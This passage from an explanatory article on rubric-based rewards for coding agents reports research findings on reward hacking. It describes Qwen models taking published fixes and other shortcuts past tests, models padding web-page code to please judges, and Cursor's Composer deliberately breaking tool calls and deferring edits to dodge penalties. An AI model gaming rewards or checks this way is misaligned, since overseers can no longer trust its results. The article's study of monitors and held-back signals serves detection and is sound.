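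| Passing patch | Quality factor | Credit from tests alone | Credit with grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule, uses the library's helper | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Correct rule, slightly longer | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Correct rule, plus an unneeded edit | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| `year != 1900` | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The scaling mattered. When Dong and colleagues lowered the credit for weaker patches without transferring that credit to better ones, the penalties for failed attempts outweighed the rewards for successful ones. The average length of a training run more than doubled in 30 steps, and performance became unstable.

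After 28 training steps, the model trained with grading passed 62.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on tests alone. But the tests-only model had scored 58.5% at step 20, so stopping its training then would have removed much of the gap. Claude Opus 5 graded both models' patches for 30 tasks without knowing which model wrote them, and gave the model trained with grading an average of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the tests-only model.

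Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the training grader, so this shows that the model learned to satisfy them, not that maintainers would merge more of its patches. The `year != 1900` patch still earns a small positive credit. A team that considers such a patch worthless would do better to count it as a failure.

Other groups use rubrics to judge how an agent works. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a model choose among several possible next steps by criteria such as whether the agent gained useful information or repeated mistakes. It kept a run for training only if the final patch passed the tests, and reports better test results than from selecting runs by tests alone. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a separate rubric for each issue, which can include the files the agent should change. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) stops each training attempt after 40 steps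 and rewards the unfinished work by a rubric score. It reports that this made training steadier and used fewer tokens.

### How agents exploited the rewards

The Qwen Team found that a model rewarded only for passing tests, regardless of how it got its answer, learned to find published fixes and use other shortcuts. The team then trained a version with a monitor that read each run and penalised such behaviour. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

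| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model without the monitor had a pass rate almost eight points higher, so someone who saw only that rate would have preferred it. The improvement in honest passes looks large, but the monitor also counted them, so any shortcut it missed would count as an honest pass. The team tried to limit this by having another agent look for new tricks during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

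The same team found that when judges saw only screenshots and source code, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer web-page code. A judge that operated the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, avoided this problem and led to better test scores. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

Feedback from real users has its own loopholes. Jackson and colleagues trained Cursor's Composer model on how users responded to it, sometimes releasing a new version every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the company measured them itself.

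Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. At first Cursor discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. This can happen when missing results don't count against an agent. Composer later learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both rewards. For a later version, Cursor describes inserting written feedback exactly where a mistake occurred, a method it used for coding style among other things.

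The clearest measurements of rubric exploitation come from medicine and science, not code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models with one judge and checked their answers with three stronger ones. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three stronger judges rejected.

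With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when only one part was met. A coding rubric that asks for "tests for 1900 and 2000" can lead to the same error, so splitting it into two criteria is safer.

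Training with the stronger judge wasn't enough on its own. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who saw no rubric still preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points but was less accurate and less concise. Its rubric rewarded including things and contained too little about leaving out what was wrong or unnecessary.

### Holding a signal back

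A project can detect such a failure by keeping at least one signal out of training, prompt tuning and the choice between versions. If the training reward rises and the held-back signal doesn't, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the grader.

The held-back signal is more useful if it fails for different reasons from the reward. A second model given the same rubric may make the same mistakes, so Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three different companies and also tried judges without a rubric. For a coding agent, a team could hold back tests written by a different person, blinded reviews by maintainers, or follow-up fixes. Follow-up fixes are hard for an agent to influence directly, but they arrive too late to guide a week-long training run.

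*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a less demanding precaution, again on medical and scientific answers. At each training step it leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward, so that the model can't rely on the same criteria every time. Leaving out 30 to 50% worked best. The researchers still used a stronger judge, held back from training, to check whether the method had helped, because the training judge's scores couldn't have shown this.

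A held-back signal becomes less reliable if you keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests ten versions of an agent on 200 tasks and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate. If all ten have a true rate of 34%, the winner will score about 39% on average, through luck. That gap of about five points is as large as B's lead over A. The team can use those results to choose a version, but it needs fresh tasks to measure how good that version is.
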